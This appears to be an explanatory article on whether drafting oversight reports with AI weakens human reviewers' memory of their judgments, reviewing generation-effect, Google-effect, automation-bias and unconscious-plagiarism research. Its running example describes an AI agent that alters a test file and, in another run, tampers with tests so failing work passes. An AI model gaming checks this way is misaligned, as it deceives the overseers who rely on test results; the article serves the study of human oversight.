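# Does drafting with AI weaken a human overseer's grasp of their own judgments?

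## The question, the reviewer's task and the measures used

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system, and they list detecting errors among the ways it can succeed. Overseers, whom most workplaces would call reviewers, read logs, grade answers, check code and write up their conclusions. Many now write with a language model, which supplies some of the ideas, some of the wording, or both. People remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read, a finding psychologists call the generation effect. This raises the concern that reviewers who draft with AI may sign judgments they can no longer explain or correct.

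Suppose a reviewer at a testing institute must decide whether an AI agent (a language model that can use tools and act over many steps) kept to its instructions during several days of work on a research task. The log is hundreds of pages long. The reviewer reads some parts closely and skims others, has a language model draft the report, then edits and signs it. The report clears the agent, concluding that a strange-looking change to a test file was a repair and not an attempt to make failing work pass. A month later, a colleague discovers that the same agent tampered with tests in another run and asks whether the conclusion still holds.

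Logs of this size are already routine. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that uses language models to label the phases of a long agent run and links every label to the log. In the demonstration, an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 89% of them from sub-agents to which the main agent had delegated work. The human reviewer is still responsible for deciding what the evidence supports, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that errors by the labelling models can be hard to verify.

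The reviewer also can't just look at the agent's final product, because agents sometimes reach the right output for the wrong reasons, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) concludes that users have to review the agent's working as well. People find this hard even when they have the log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that participants who checked an agent through a verbose display of its steps missed small errors with large consequences.

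### Why AI oversight depends on it

Oversight of AI systems today "bottoms out in human judgement" (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*), while each new generation of models gives evaluators longer and more complex outputs to judge. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues trace human judgments through the whole development process, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that splitting a hard judgment into smaller ones, in the hope that each will be easy, still leaves some hard ones. For example, somebody has to decide how much one experiment reveals about whether a different AI system is scheming, and experts may disagree.

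Meanwhile, the people responsible for overseeing AI's work are reading less of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It proposes a check similar to the month-later question in the example. Independent auditors would ask the responsible people to explain their work without AI help, much as in a thesis defence, and development would stop if they could not.

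### Four things a reviewer can lose

Grasp of a judgment, as a colleague's question a month later would test it, consists of four abilities:

- remembering the verdict (the reviewer cleared the agent);
- remembering the reasons (why the change to the test file looked like a repair);
- source memory, which is remembering where a piece of content came from (whether the reviewer worked out the repair explanation from the log or met it in the AI's draft);
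- seeing that the judgment is wrong, if it is.

A reviewer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. They might remember the verdict but none of the reasons. They might fluently give reasons they sincerely believe are their own, when all of them came from the language model. Or they might have forgotten the whole case but still spot the mistake within minutes of rereading the log. That last reviewer would fail if only memory were tested, even though they did the job for safety purposes.

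An overseer can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. One who distrusts everything, for example, will reject plenty of faulty work by accident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested AI models as overseers, counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer rejects a faulty recommendation and names the requirement it violated. Studies of human reviewers also need to distinguish correct verdicts from correct reasons.

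The reviewer hardly needs to remember the verdict, because anyone can look it up in the report. Remembering the reasons matters more, because a report drafted by AI contains plausible reasons written by a language model, which may not be the reasons the reviewer had. Links to the log help, since the reviewer can reread the evidence. But the reviewer in the example has to decide what to reread, and that depends on knowing which claims they checked the first time and which they accepted without checking.

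### From an AI draft to a missed error

The suspected causal chain goes like this:

AI drafts → the person produces less → memory and ownership weaken → later errors go uncaught

Ownership here means psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) defend a broader version of the same idea, that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of AI systems wears down the capacities needed to oversee them. Their position paper assembles findings from many fields. Bodkin and colleagues build their case in a similar way, citing one experiment on recall after essay writing and another on developers learning a programming library. Each experiment can support one link in the argument, but combining them is an inference because their participants, tasks and outcomes differ.

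Any of these links could fail. A reviewer who saves two hours of writing might use them to read the log, and so think more about the case. Producing less of the text might weaken memory for the wording but not for the verdict. People who feel that a report is theirs may check it more carefully, or they may defend it more stubbornly. Ownership is also easy to confuse with accountability. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who saw themselves as accountable verified more, but the reviewer who signs a report is accountable for it whoever wrote the sentences.

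The last link might even be reversed. Authors know what they meant, and may read their intention into a sentence that does not express it. A reader who did not write the text lacks that knowledge, so distance could make for a better critic. If so, AI drafting might weaken a reviewer's memory of a report but help them notice its errors. Mitchell and colleagues expect the opposite. They describe developers who become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and then struggle to find even simple faults. The two claims may concern different kinds of distance. The critic did not write the text but reads it closely, whereas a developer who has stopped following the agent's work has not paid attention to it. A reviewer using an AI draft can be distant from the report in both ways.

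### Who writes first

"Writing with AI" covers arrangements that leave the person with very different amounts of work.

| Arrangement | Source of the ideas | Source of the first wording | What the person does with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person drafts and the AI edits | The person | The person | Writes it, then accepts or rejects changes |
| The person outlines and the AI writes | Mostly the person | The AI | Checks the prose against the outline |
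| The AI drafts and the person edits | Mostly the AI | The AI | Corrects, cuts and adds |

If the suspected chain is right, the harm should be smallest when the person writes the draft and largest when the AI does. The outline arrangement is the most informative because it separates ideas from wording, so it can show which of the two a person has to produce to remember.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes PaperMentor, a tool that comments on a researcher's draft and leaves the writing to the researcher. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) classifies writing tools partly by how people use the AI's output, and notes designs that keep the AI in a separate workspace so that only the writer changes the text. The survey describes a general shift from "AI writes for you" to "AI writes with you". But even under writing *with* you, it lists initial drafting as a mechanical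 job for the AI, alongside citation formatting, and leaves argument and judgment to the person. The dispute is over whether drafting is mechanical in that sense.

In the running example, the AI drafts and the reviewer edits. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) had beginners write audio description, the spoken narration that describes what is on screen for blind viewers. Good AI drafts cut their time by more than half, though editors could miss subtle inaccuracies or stick to the draft's wording. Research on agent oversight also uses this arrangement. For the reference answers in its benchmarks, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) relied on models to propose and people to review. In one dataset, the reviewers kept 486 of 500 drafts without changing the meaning. The drafts may have been excellent, or the reviewers may have gone along with them, and the retention count is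 consistent with both. In another dataset, the reviewers kept only 322 of 484 model proposals, so they were not approving everything by habit.

### Catching errors, and automation bias

Two numbers, the catch rate and the false alarm rate, describe how well a reviewer finds errors. Suppose a draft report contains 100 factual claims, of which 20 are false. A reviewer who flags 15 of the 20 false claims has a catch rate of 75%. If they also flag 8 of the 80 true claims, their false alarm rate is 10%. Both figures are needed, because a reviewer who flags all 100 claims has a perfect catch rate without having distinguished the false claims from the true ones.

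Some studies combine the two into a measure of sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The reviewer above scores about 2.0. *Beyond Accuracy* explains its measures with an overseer that rejects 99% of faulty recommendations and 58% of sound ones, for a score of about 2.1. So the two tell good work from bad about equally well, and the large difference in their catch rates comes almost entirely from how readily they object.

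Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it similarly. The bias produces omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out, and commission errors, where they act on the machine's bad advice.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students nine prescribing scenarios, each with one drug that the patient should not have. The software correctly warned about the dangerous drug in some scenarios, gave no warnings in others, and in the rest missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one. The students caught the dangerous drug in 50.9% of scenarios with no warnings, 91.7% with correct warnings and 22.2% with wrong ones. They withheld the safe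 drug in 7.4% of scenarios with no warnings and in 64.3% when the software wrongly warned against it. They could consult a drug reference throughout and had instructions to double-check.

Expertise offers only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in *Complacency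 and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions do not prevent this bias.

An AI draft can lead to both kinds of error. Omitting an event is like failing to give a warning, and including a false sentence is like giving bad advice. But automation bias acts during the review, so it can make the reviewer in the example miss the tampering even on the day they sign, when they still remember every detail. Without a separate memory test, finding that reviewers miss more errors after AI drafting would therefore not show that forgetting was the cause.

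### Comparing groups

Some studies report their results as odds, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not, so a probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If a new procedure raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 80%, the odds of a catch rise from 1.5 to 4. That is an odds ratio of about 2.7, but reviewers catch only 1.33 times as many errors. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives a real example, a subsidy for malaria tests, where an odds ratio of 2.7 corresponded to people being 1.45 times as likely to take a test. For rare events, the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities are nearly equal. Even the ratio of probabilities can mislead, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 45% to 90% are both a doubling, as *What’s the Risk* points out.

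Memory scores need a different measure, because one experiment counts recalled sentences and another counts correct quiz answers. Researchers usually use a standardised effect size, most often Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If people who wrote a report themselves recall 12 of its points on average, people who edited an AI draft recall 10, and the standard deviation in both groups is 4, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' scores overlap a great deal. If *d* is 0.5 and scores are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen writer would recall more than a randomly chosen editor about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends such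 measures for comparing studies and distinguishes experiments that test the same people under both conditions from those that use different people for each. The same two-point difference can yield a different effect size in the two designs.

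## Memory experiments: producing text compared with reading or storing it

The link from producing less to remembering less has the longest experimental record of any in the suspected chain. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether people remember a word better when they come up with it themselves. They gave students at the University of Toronto stacks of cards, each stack with a rule such as "synonym". In the generate condition, a card showed one word and the first letter of another, such as *rapid–f*, and the student supplied *fast*. In the read condition, the card showed *rapid–fast*. Students in both conditions said both words aloud.

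People who can say anything may choose words they find memorable. The rule and the letter left little choice, so both groups had almost the same words to remember and differed only in whether they produced or read the second word.

In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 cards, some generating words and others reading them, and then had to pick those words out of sets of three. The students who had generated the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their correct answers. The advantage also appeared when the same students generated some words and read others, when nobody had warned them of a test, and when they had to write the words down from memory without hints.

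Slamecka and Graf also tested whether producing a word improved memory for the cue word shown with it. Students who produced *cave* as a rhyme for *save* later recognised *cave* better than readers did, but not *save*. In a recall test, students remembered 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read. For the accompanying cue words, the figures were 53% and 51%. It was unclear from these data whether the two gains differed.

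Extra study time does not explain the effect. Students had four seconds for each of the timed cards, and the readers could see the answer immediately. Effort does not explain it well either. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, combined 126 articles containing 310 experiments. Generating improved memory over reading by about 18 percentage points when the task was easy and 17 when it was hard, though each study defined "hard" in its own way. If that is right, any memory benefit from writing a report by hand does not come from the effort alone. McCurdy and colleagues favour the explanation that generating an item makes it more distinct and also ties it more firmly to the material around it.

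### How much generating helps, and when

In *The generation effect*, Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) combined 445 effect sizes from 86 studies and found an average of 0.40. If that figure came from two separate groups, a randomly chosen person who generated the material would outscore a randomly chosen person who read it about 61% of the time. McCurdy and colleagues found that people remembered 58% of what they generated and 48% of what they read. Small experiments tended to find larger benefits than big ones, which may mean that some disappointing results were never published. Adjusting for this reduces the benefit from 10 percentage points to about 8.

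Results vary a good deal around the averages. The table shows the share of items people remembered under different conditions in the analysis by McCurdy and colleagues.

| Condition | Items read | Items generated |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 48% | 58% |
| Recognition test (pick out the item) | 62% | 77% |
| Cued recall (a hint is given) | 53% | 66% |
| Free recall (no hint) | 27% | 36% |
| Mixed list (the person generates some items and reads others) | 45% | 59% |
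| Pure list (the person only generates or only reads) | 49% | 60% |
| 25 items or fewer | 47% | 59% |
| More than 50 items | 52% | 58% |
| Test straight away | 48% | 58% |
| Test after more than a day | 44% | 61% |

Answering a colleague who asks why the reviewer cleared the agent is much like a free recall test, whereas rereading the report is closer to a recognition test. Generating items instead of reading them raises scores by fewer points in free recall than in recognition, but free recall scores are much lower to begin with, so people who generated the items recall about a third more of them than people who read them.

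Delay matters for a question that comes a month later, because the advantage is larger after more than a day than straight away, mostly because memory for read items is worse. The short and long delays come from different experiments, so the table does not show how the same people's memory changed over time. In an experiment that did compare delays (Mulligan and Peterson, 2015, cited by McCurdy and colleagues), readers did better than generators on an immediate free recall test, but two days later the generators had forgotten less and were slightly ahead. A test on the day of signing could therefore miss a difference that shows up later.

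The benefit is also somewhat larger when people don't expect a test (about 12 points, compared with 9 when they do), because readers who know a test is coming read more carefully, while people who produce the text do about equally well either way. Reviewers usually don't expect a test, since they write to finish a case and not to memorise it. But the gain shrinks to about 6 points with more than 50 items, and a report on a long agent run could easily contain more than 50 claims.

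McCurdy and colleagues sorted generation tasks by how much they constrained the answer. The loosest gave only a cue word (*open–*), the middle group added a rule ("give the opposite"), and the tightest also gave some letters (*open–cl*). In free recall, people remembered 48% of what they generated in the loosest tasks, 35% in the middle group and 30% in the tightest. Recognition tests showed no reliable difference.

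Writing a report from scratch is far less constrained than any of these tasks, so the classic word-pair result may understate what a writer gains. However, the comparison is between different studies, and less constrained tasks let people choose words they find easy to remember, a problem Slamecka and Graf designed their task to avoid. McCurdy and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the whole difference. It matters little for a working reviewer, who also benefits from choosing memorable words when writing their own report.

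### From word lists to connected text

The generation effect is less dependable in connected text, such as a report, than in lists of word pairs. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) combined 129 effect sizes from 20 studies with 3,551 participants. The average effect was 0.41, almost the same as for words. Limiting everyone's study time did not remove the benefit.

In these studies, "text generation" meant filling in missing letters ("s_me lett_rs ar_ mis_in_"), completing words, or putting scrambled sentences back in order. The researchers compared participants who did this with people who read the intact text. As with the word pairs, this design has the advantage that both groups end up with identical text. But participants never composed anything of their own, so the design leaves out most of what a writer does, such as deciding what to claim and what supports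 it.

The average looks less solid when the studies are separated by date, publication status and text length. Studies up to 2000 found an effect of 0.63, while later ones found only 0.28. Unpublished theses found 0.21, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For texts of more than 900 words the estimate was 0.05, but it rests on 12 effect sizes and its margin of error runs from −0.26 to 0.37, so a modest benefit remains possible. Most reports on agent runs would fall into this longest category, which has the least evidence.

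The benefit also depends on the kind of test. Free recall showed the smallest benefit with word lists but the largest with texts, 0.60 compared with 0.27 for cued recall. The benefit for texts did not grow after one or two weeks, although few studies waited that long. Applying the word-list figures for delay or test type directly to reports would therefore be unwise.

Schindler and Richter also separated memory for what a text stated from deeper understanding, such as connecting facts from different passages. The effect was 0.42 for stated facts and 0.21 for deeper understanding, but the second estimate comes from only six effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. A reviewer who has to defend a verdict needs this deeper understanding. Remembering that the report mentions a test file is much less useful than remembering how the change to that file fits with what the agent did an hour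 earlier.

One theory holds that generating text helps memory when it prompts thinking that the text does not already prompt. Stories already lead readers to connect events, so readers gain from attending to single words. Explanatory texts draw attention to individual facts, so readers gain from having to work out how the facts connect. In explanatory texts, reordering sentences had an effect of 0.77, compared with 0.23 for filling in letters. In stories, reordering had the smaller effect (0.36 against 0.57), but that difference was not statistically significant, and individual experiments on the theory have disagreed. An oversight report is an explanatory text, so if the theory holds, a reviewer would remember it better from deciding how its evidence fits together than from choosing the words.

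### Prompting, outlining and editing

These experiments predate drafting with language models or ignore it, so what follows is extrapolation.

A person who prompts a model generates the prompt and reads the reply. In the recognition experiment with rhymes, generating a word improved memory for that word only, which suggests that people will remember their prompts better than the replies. How much that helps depends on what the prompt contains. A prompt that states the verdict and the three observations behind it contains most of what the reviewer would later need, whereas "Write up my review of this log" contains nothing about the case.

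Outlining seems to help memory more than its share of the typing would suggest. The outliner produces and orders the main points, and the reordering results for explanatory texts suggest that ordering alone can help, even when someone else wrote every sentence. A reviewer who outlines a report might forget its wording but still be able to reconstruct its argument, which would be acceptable because the wording is on file.

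Editing an AI draft is mostly reading. Schindler and Richter did not count reading a text and then doing something with it as generation, so their average is weak evidence about editing. Editors do generate the sentences they rewrite, so they are like someone with a mixed list. In the table, people with mixed lists remembered generated items about as well as people with pure lists did, but remembered read items slightly worse (45% compared with 49%). One explanation is that people who do both give more attention to the generated items and less to the others. McCurdy and colleagues reject this as an explanation of the whole effect, because generating also helps with pure lists, but it could explain why the gap is bigger with mixed lists. Editors would then remember their own corrections well and the untouched sentences a little worse than if they had only read the draft. In the running example,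 the sentence that called the change to the test file a repair was one of the untouched sentences.

The findings above concern the text, but the reviewer also has to reach a verdict. McCurdy and colleagues mention research in which readers remembered the inferences they drew from a text better than what it stated outright. A reviewer who works out from the log that the change was a repair has generated that conclusion, even if the AI writes it up, while a reviewer who first sees it in the AI's draft has read it. On this view, a reviewer who finishes judging before opening the draft keeps much of the memory benefit, and the order of the steps matters more than who writes the sentences. This is plausible, but word-pair and letter-completion experiments cannot confirm it because participants didn't have to judge anything. The experiments also didn't measure whether people who remembered more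 caught more errors.

### Remembering where to look

People have always relied on others to remember some things for them. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory, a division of memory in which each partner remembers who knows what. The Wilson Quarterly's *Internet Hasn't So Much Diminished Our Memory as Tweaked It* gives the example of a married couple. The wife knows the family's Social Security numbers, the husband knows when the cars need an oil change, and each knows to ask the other.

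In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) asked whether people treat computers as partners of this kind. Participants typed trivia statements into a computer, believing that it would either save or erase them. Those who expected the computer to save the statements recalled fewer of them. Participants also remembered where the computer had stored a statement better than they remembered the statement itself, though a location is simpler to remember than a sentence. A separate experiment tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of computers. After easy or hard questions, participants named the colour of printed words. They were slower with computer-related words such as *Google*, especially after hard questions, as if the words' meaning had distracted them.

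The experiments behind the "Google effect" did not use the internet, although the effect became famous as a finding about internet use. The British Psychological Society pointed out that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have produced the same result. This makes the finding more relevant to AI drafting, because if the effect comes from expecting to find the information again, it should apply to a saved report or a chat history as much as to a search engine.

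### Which of the results held up

The best-known failed replication from the Sparrow paper did not test memory, which makes the replication record easy to misread. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, and according to McGill University's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* they found a similar result for 62% of them. From the Sparrow paper they chose the colour-naming experiment. The replication failed with the first 104 participants and again after the team added 130 more. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, a record of replication attempts, gives p-values of 0.26 and 0.45, both well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

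Sparrow objected to the procedure. The original participants had to remember a new six-digit number for every word, whereas the replication gave them one number for a whole block of words. The replication also showed words repeatedly, and by then some of the computer terms were obsolete. Camerer's team had asked the original researchers for materials and received none. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, a 2020 replication from Berlin, addressed these objections. The experimenters gave participants a new number for each word, showed each word only once and replaced the old terms with current ones such as *WhatsApp*. After hard questions, the 89 participants in the main analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to ordinary ones. The data were about five times more likely if the predicted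 effect did not exist than if it did.

The saved-or-erased experiment, which matters more for a reviewer, has a mixed record. According to The Hechinger Report, researchers at a 2018 psychology conference described repeated failures to find better memory for deleted information. In *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, Schooler and Storm (2021) identified a condition that may explain some of these failures. Their participants first completed a practice phase in which the computer saved information either reliably or unreliably. Those who had seen it save reliably remembered deleted statements better than saved ones, while the others showed no such difference. A second experiment found the effect again with trivia on ten topics.

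This is the best evidence that the effect is real, and the condition makes sense because people should not rely on a store they have just seen fail. But the explanation was proposed after earlier experiments had failed to find the effect, and it does not show that participants in those experiments distrusted the computer. Two studies disagree, but each tested only 20 people, too few to settle the question. Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, reports lower recall for information that people expected to find saved, while *Googling to forget*, a student replication, found no effect.

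In *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis of the effects of intensive internet searching, Gong and Yang (2024) found that people with a larger knowledge base were less susceptible to those effects. If this carries over to oversight, experienced reviewers are less at risk. But the meta-analysis covers search habits in general, so it cannot replace further replications of the saved-or-erased test.

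### What saving frees up

Forgetting a saved file may help people remember new material. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had volunteers study a file containing eight words, then either save it or close it without saving, and then study a second file. Scientific American reports that those who saved the first file remembered more of the second. Saving made no difference when the first file held only two words, presumably because so few words did not interfere with remembering the next list. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes an experiment with 48 undergraduates in which the benefit disappeared when students learned that the first file might not save properly.

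A reviewer who handles several cases a week could benefit from this effect. Once a report is saved, its details no longer compete with those of the next log, so the reviewer may judge the next case better. A memory test on the old case would measure only what the reviewer had forgotten. But an old case, unlike an old word list, can help with a new one. For example, a colleague who finds the same agent tampering with tests in another run relies on someone to remember the first case and connect the two.

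Storm reports on the lab page *Benjamin Storm* that looking something up online can affect how people judge their own memory and how readily they turn to the internet for other information.

### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

People who rely on an outside store of information can lose track of how much they know without it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Memory* (2022) lists this as one of two main effects of search engines on memory, the other being that people make less effort to remember. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had people look up explanations online and then rate how well they could explain unrelated topics. The searchers rated themselves higher than people who had not searched. Ward (2021) found that people who used Google to answer general knowledge questions overestimated how well they would do later without it.

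For a reviewer, this error could be worse than forgetting, because a reviewer who wrongly believes they know a case will answer a colleague from memory, without reopening the log as they would if they knew they had forgotten it. Source-monitoring experiments directly test a separate question, whether people can tell which particular ideas came from an outside source.

Chatbots may not have the same effect on confidence. In PsyPost, one of two marketing professors describes seven studies they ran with more than 10,000 participants. Most participants learned about a topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a language model or ordinary web search, and then wrote advice to a friend. Those who used the language model felt they had learned less, and they put less effort into the advice. Fisher and colleagues compared searching with not searching, whereas these studies compared using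 a chatbot with searching, so the findings don't contradict each other. Chatbot users could feel less knowledgeable than people who searched and still overrate what they know.

The closest large experiment to offloading memory onto a chatbot mainly concerns learning and effort. *Navigating Knowledge Gaps* (Bhatia, Chand and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, takes the idea that hard questions make people think of computers and extends it from Google to AI systems. That idea has the weakest replication record of any part of the Sparrow paper, and it concerns what people think of when they lack an answer, not what they remember. A reviewer would learn more from a chatbot version of the saved-or-erased experiment. Participants would work through a case with a model, be told whether the conversation would be saved or erased, and later explain their conclusions without it.

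### Is an AI draft a memory partner?

Transactive memory works only if the partner holds the information and the person knows the partner has it. The husband in the example can safely forget the Social Security numbers because his wife remembers them. If each wrongly assumed that the other knew the numbers, the family would have lost them.

In the running example, the saved conversation contains the reviewer's prompts and the model's draft, which may well include the sentence that calls the change to the test file a repair. It does not show whether the reviewer opened the file, compared the two versions, or read the sentence and found it reasonable, because the reviewer never put their reasons for accepting the claim into the conversation. Asking the model a month later could make things worse. It can produce a fluent explanation of why the change looked like a repair, but it would be composing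 a new argument from the log and the draft, with no access to what the reviewer was thinking.

The experiments by Schooler and Storm suggest why this matters, because the results depended on whether people had seen that saving worked. An AI draft with headings, evidence and links to the log looks like a complete record. A reviewer who trusts it may not try to remember their own reasons, assuming the report contains them. Knowing what the record leaves out gives a reviewer grounds to write those reasons down.

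However, this analogy is limited as an argument against AI drafting, because a report written by hand also ends up on file. If people forget what they expect to find again, they should forget the contents of their own reports too, and the saved-or-erased experiments give no reason to think they would forget AI drafts more. Participants in those experiments had also typed in the information themselves, whereas an editor may have skimmed parts of an AI draft so lightly that there was little to forget.

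A reviewer who writes the report has to give some reason for their judgment. Even a poor reason shows them a month later roughly what they were thinking, which an AI draft does not do.

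## Source tests: remembering which ideas and sentences were one's own

When a colleague questions the verdict, a reviewer who knows that the repair explanation came from the AI's draft can start by checking it, while one who wrongly believes they worked it out from the log may simply defend it.

### How people infer where a memory came from

According to the source monitoring framework, which the psychologists Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay published in 1993, people infer where a memory came from by its qualities, because memories don't include a record of their source. These qualities include remembered sights and sounds, the apparent time and place, feelings, and any mental work the person remembers doing. For example, people tend to remember a colleague's explanation in a meeting along with the colleague's voice and the room, and an explanation they worked out alone along with some of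 the effort it took.

Most of these inferences are quick and automatic. People can also check them by reasoning ("I can't have thought of that, because I hadn't opened the file yet"). Perfect and Stark (2012) note in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* that people may skip this check when a task is demanding. If a memory has few distinctive qualities, people rely on how familiar it feels or how easily it comes to mind.

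AI-assisted drafting removes some of the cues that help people remember where a text came from. A chatbot's suggestion has no speaking voice, and once it is in the document it looks like the text around it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Memory Gap* that suggestions also fit the context and that writers can edit them immediately, which may make the suggestions feel like their own. Language models also write fluently, and people can mistake fluency for a sign that they wrote a text themselves.

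The generation effect does not always extend to source memory. Zindulka and colleagues cite an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying material from the experimenter. Afterwards they were wrong about the source of much of it.

### Recalling other people's ideas as one's own

Unconscious plagiarism means presenting someone else's idea as one's own without realising it. Brown and Murphy developed the standard three-stage test for it in 1989. People in a small group first take turns suggesting solutions to a problem. Later, each person tries to recall only the solutions they suggested. Finally, each tries to think of solutions that nobody in the group suggested. Brown and Murphy found that people recalled other members' solutions as their own and offered solutions the group had already suggested as new ones.

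The recall stage is closer to the reviewer's situation, because the colleague wants to know what the reviewer worked out at the time and isn't asking for new ideas.

In real disputes over who had an idea, the accused has usually spent time developing it. Perfect, Stark and their collaborators therefore added a step in which people imagined or improved the ideas before the recall test. Imagining an idea did not increase plagiarism in that test, but improving it raised plagiarism to three times the usual level in one study, and up to 13 times when people improved the same ideas twice. The effect of improving ideas was larger after a longer delay. It persisted when the researchers offered people money to avoid plagiarising, and when they asked directly about the source of each idea instead of using free recall.

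Perfect and Stark reported two experiments in 2012, with 27 and 29 students. In the first, students in groups of four suggested unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button, each giving four per object. For a quarter of the group's ideas, including their own, they then wrote three improvements that would make them more likely to use the idea themselves. For another quarter, the three improvements had to suit an adult aged 65 or over. They rated a third quarter for how easy the idea was to imagine and how effective it would be, and they did not see the rest again. A week later they tried to recall their own ideas, with instructions not to guess. The second experiment followed the same steps with topics from the students' lives, such as how to improve their course or the city centre.

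A full group produced 64 ideas, so each treatment covered 16 of them. Each student had suggested 4 of those 16 and heard the other 12. In each cell of the table, the first number is from Experiment 1 and the second is from Experiment 2.

| What students did with the ideas | Own ideas recalled (out of 4) | Others' ideas recalled as own | Others' ideas as a share of all ideas recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
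| Nothing | 1.41; 1.69 | 0.26; 0.62 | 15.6%; 26.8% |
| Imagined them | 2.81; 2.38 | 0.50; 0.66 | 15.6%; 21.7% |
| Improved them for their own use | 2.37; 2.24 | 1.37; 1.59 | 36.6%; 41.5% |
| Improved them for an older person | 2.37; 2.28 | 1.35; 1.59 | 36.2%; 41.1% |

In the first experiment, students wrongly claimed other people's ideas as their own about five times as often when they had improved the ideas as when they had left them untouched. In the second, they did so about two and a half times as often. The shares in the last column rose less because improving ideas also helped students recall the ones that were theirs, although that gain was not statistically significant in the second experiment. Improving ideas therefore strengthened students' memory for the content but made them worse at remembering its source.

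Students who had improved earlier ideas did not plagiarise more when they had to come up with new ones. In the first experiment, the old ideas that students most often presented as new were those they had done nothing with. Students apparently recognised an idea as old if they had worked on it, even if they were wrong about who had suggested it. A reviewer in the same position would know they had seen the repair explanation before but still be wrong about where.

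### Why improving an idea makes it seem like one's own

Stronger memory does not seem to explain why people claim ideas they have improved as their own, because imagining an idea helped recall about as much as improving it did but did not increase plagiarism. To test whether the extra detail in improved ideas was responsible, Stark and Perfect had people imagine ideas that somebody else had already improved, and plagiarism did not rise.

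Believing an idea is good does not seem to make people more likely to claim it as their own. In a 2008 experiment, Perfect and Stark told participants that a panel of judges had rated their ideas, and that the rating determined how many improvements each idea needed. The ratings were in fact arbitrary. When participants later recalled the ideas, plagiarism depended on how many times they had improved an idea, not on how good they believed it was. In a later study, a partner secretly working with the researchers suggested the same ideas while posing as an expert or as a novice. The supposed expertise made no difference to recall either.

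The 2012 experiments tested whether personal relevance leads people to think that an idea they improved was theirs. Students claimed ideas they had improved for themselves at almost the same rate as ideas they had improved for an older person. If personal relevance had this effect, the first rate should have been higher. Someone improving the idea of using a brick as a doorstop, for example, may picture it in their own hallway, painted in a colour they like, and later take those details as proof that the idea was theirs.

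Perfect and Stark prefer the remaining explanation, that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as having one. People who remember doing the work therefore conclude that the idea was theirs. Perfect and Stark argue by elimination, and experiments with fewer than 30 students could miss a small effect of personal relevance, though hardly a large one.

Rewording an AI's explanation, adding a caveat or attaching a piece of evidence is much the same kind of work as the students did. On this account, a reviewer who does it carefully should be more likely to remember the explanation as their own. However, the students had heard the ideas from other people in the room and could sometimes rely on remembering who had spoken, a cue that is missing with a chatbot.

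### Source memory after working with a chatbot

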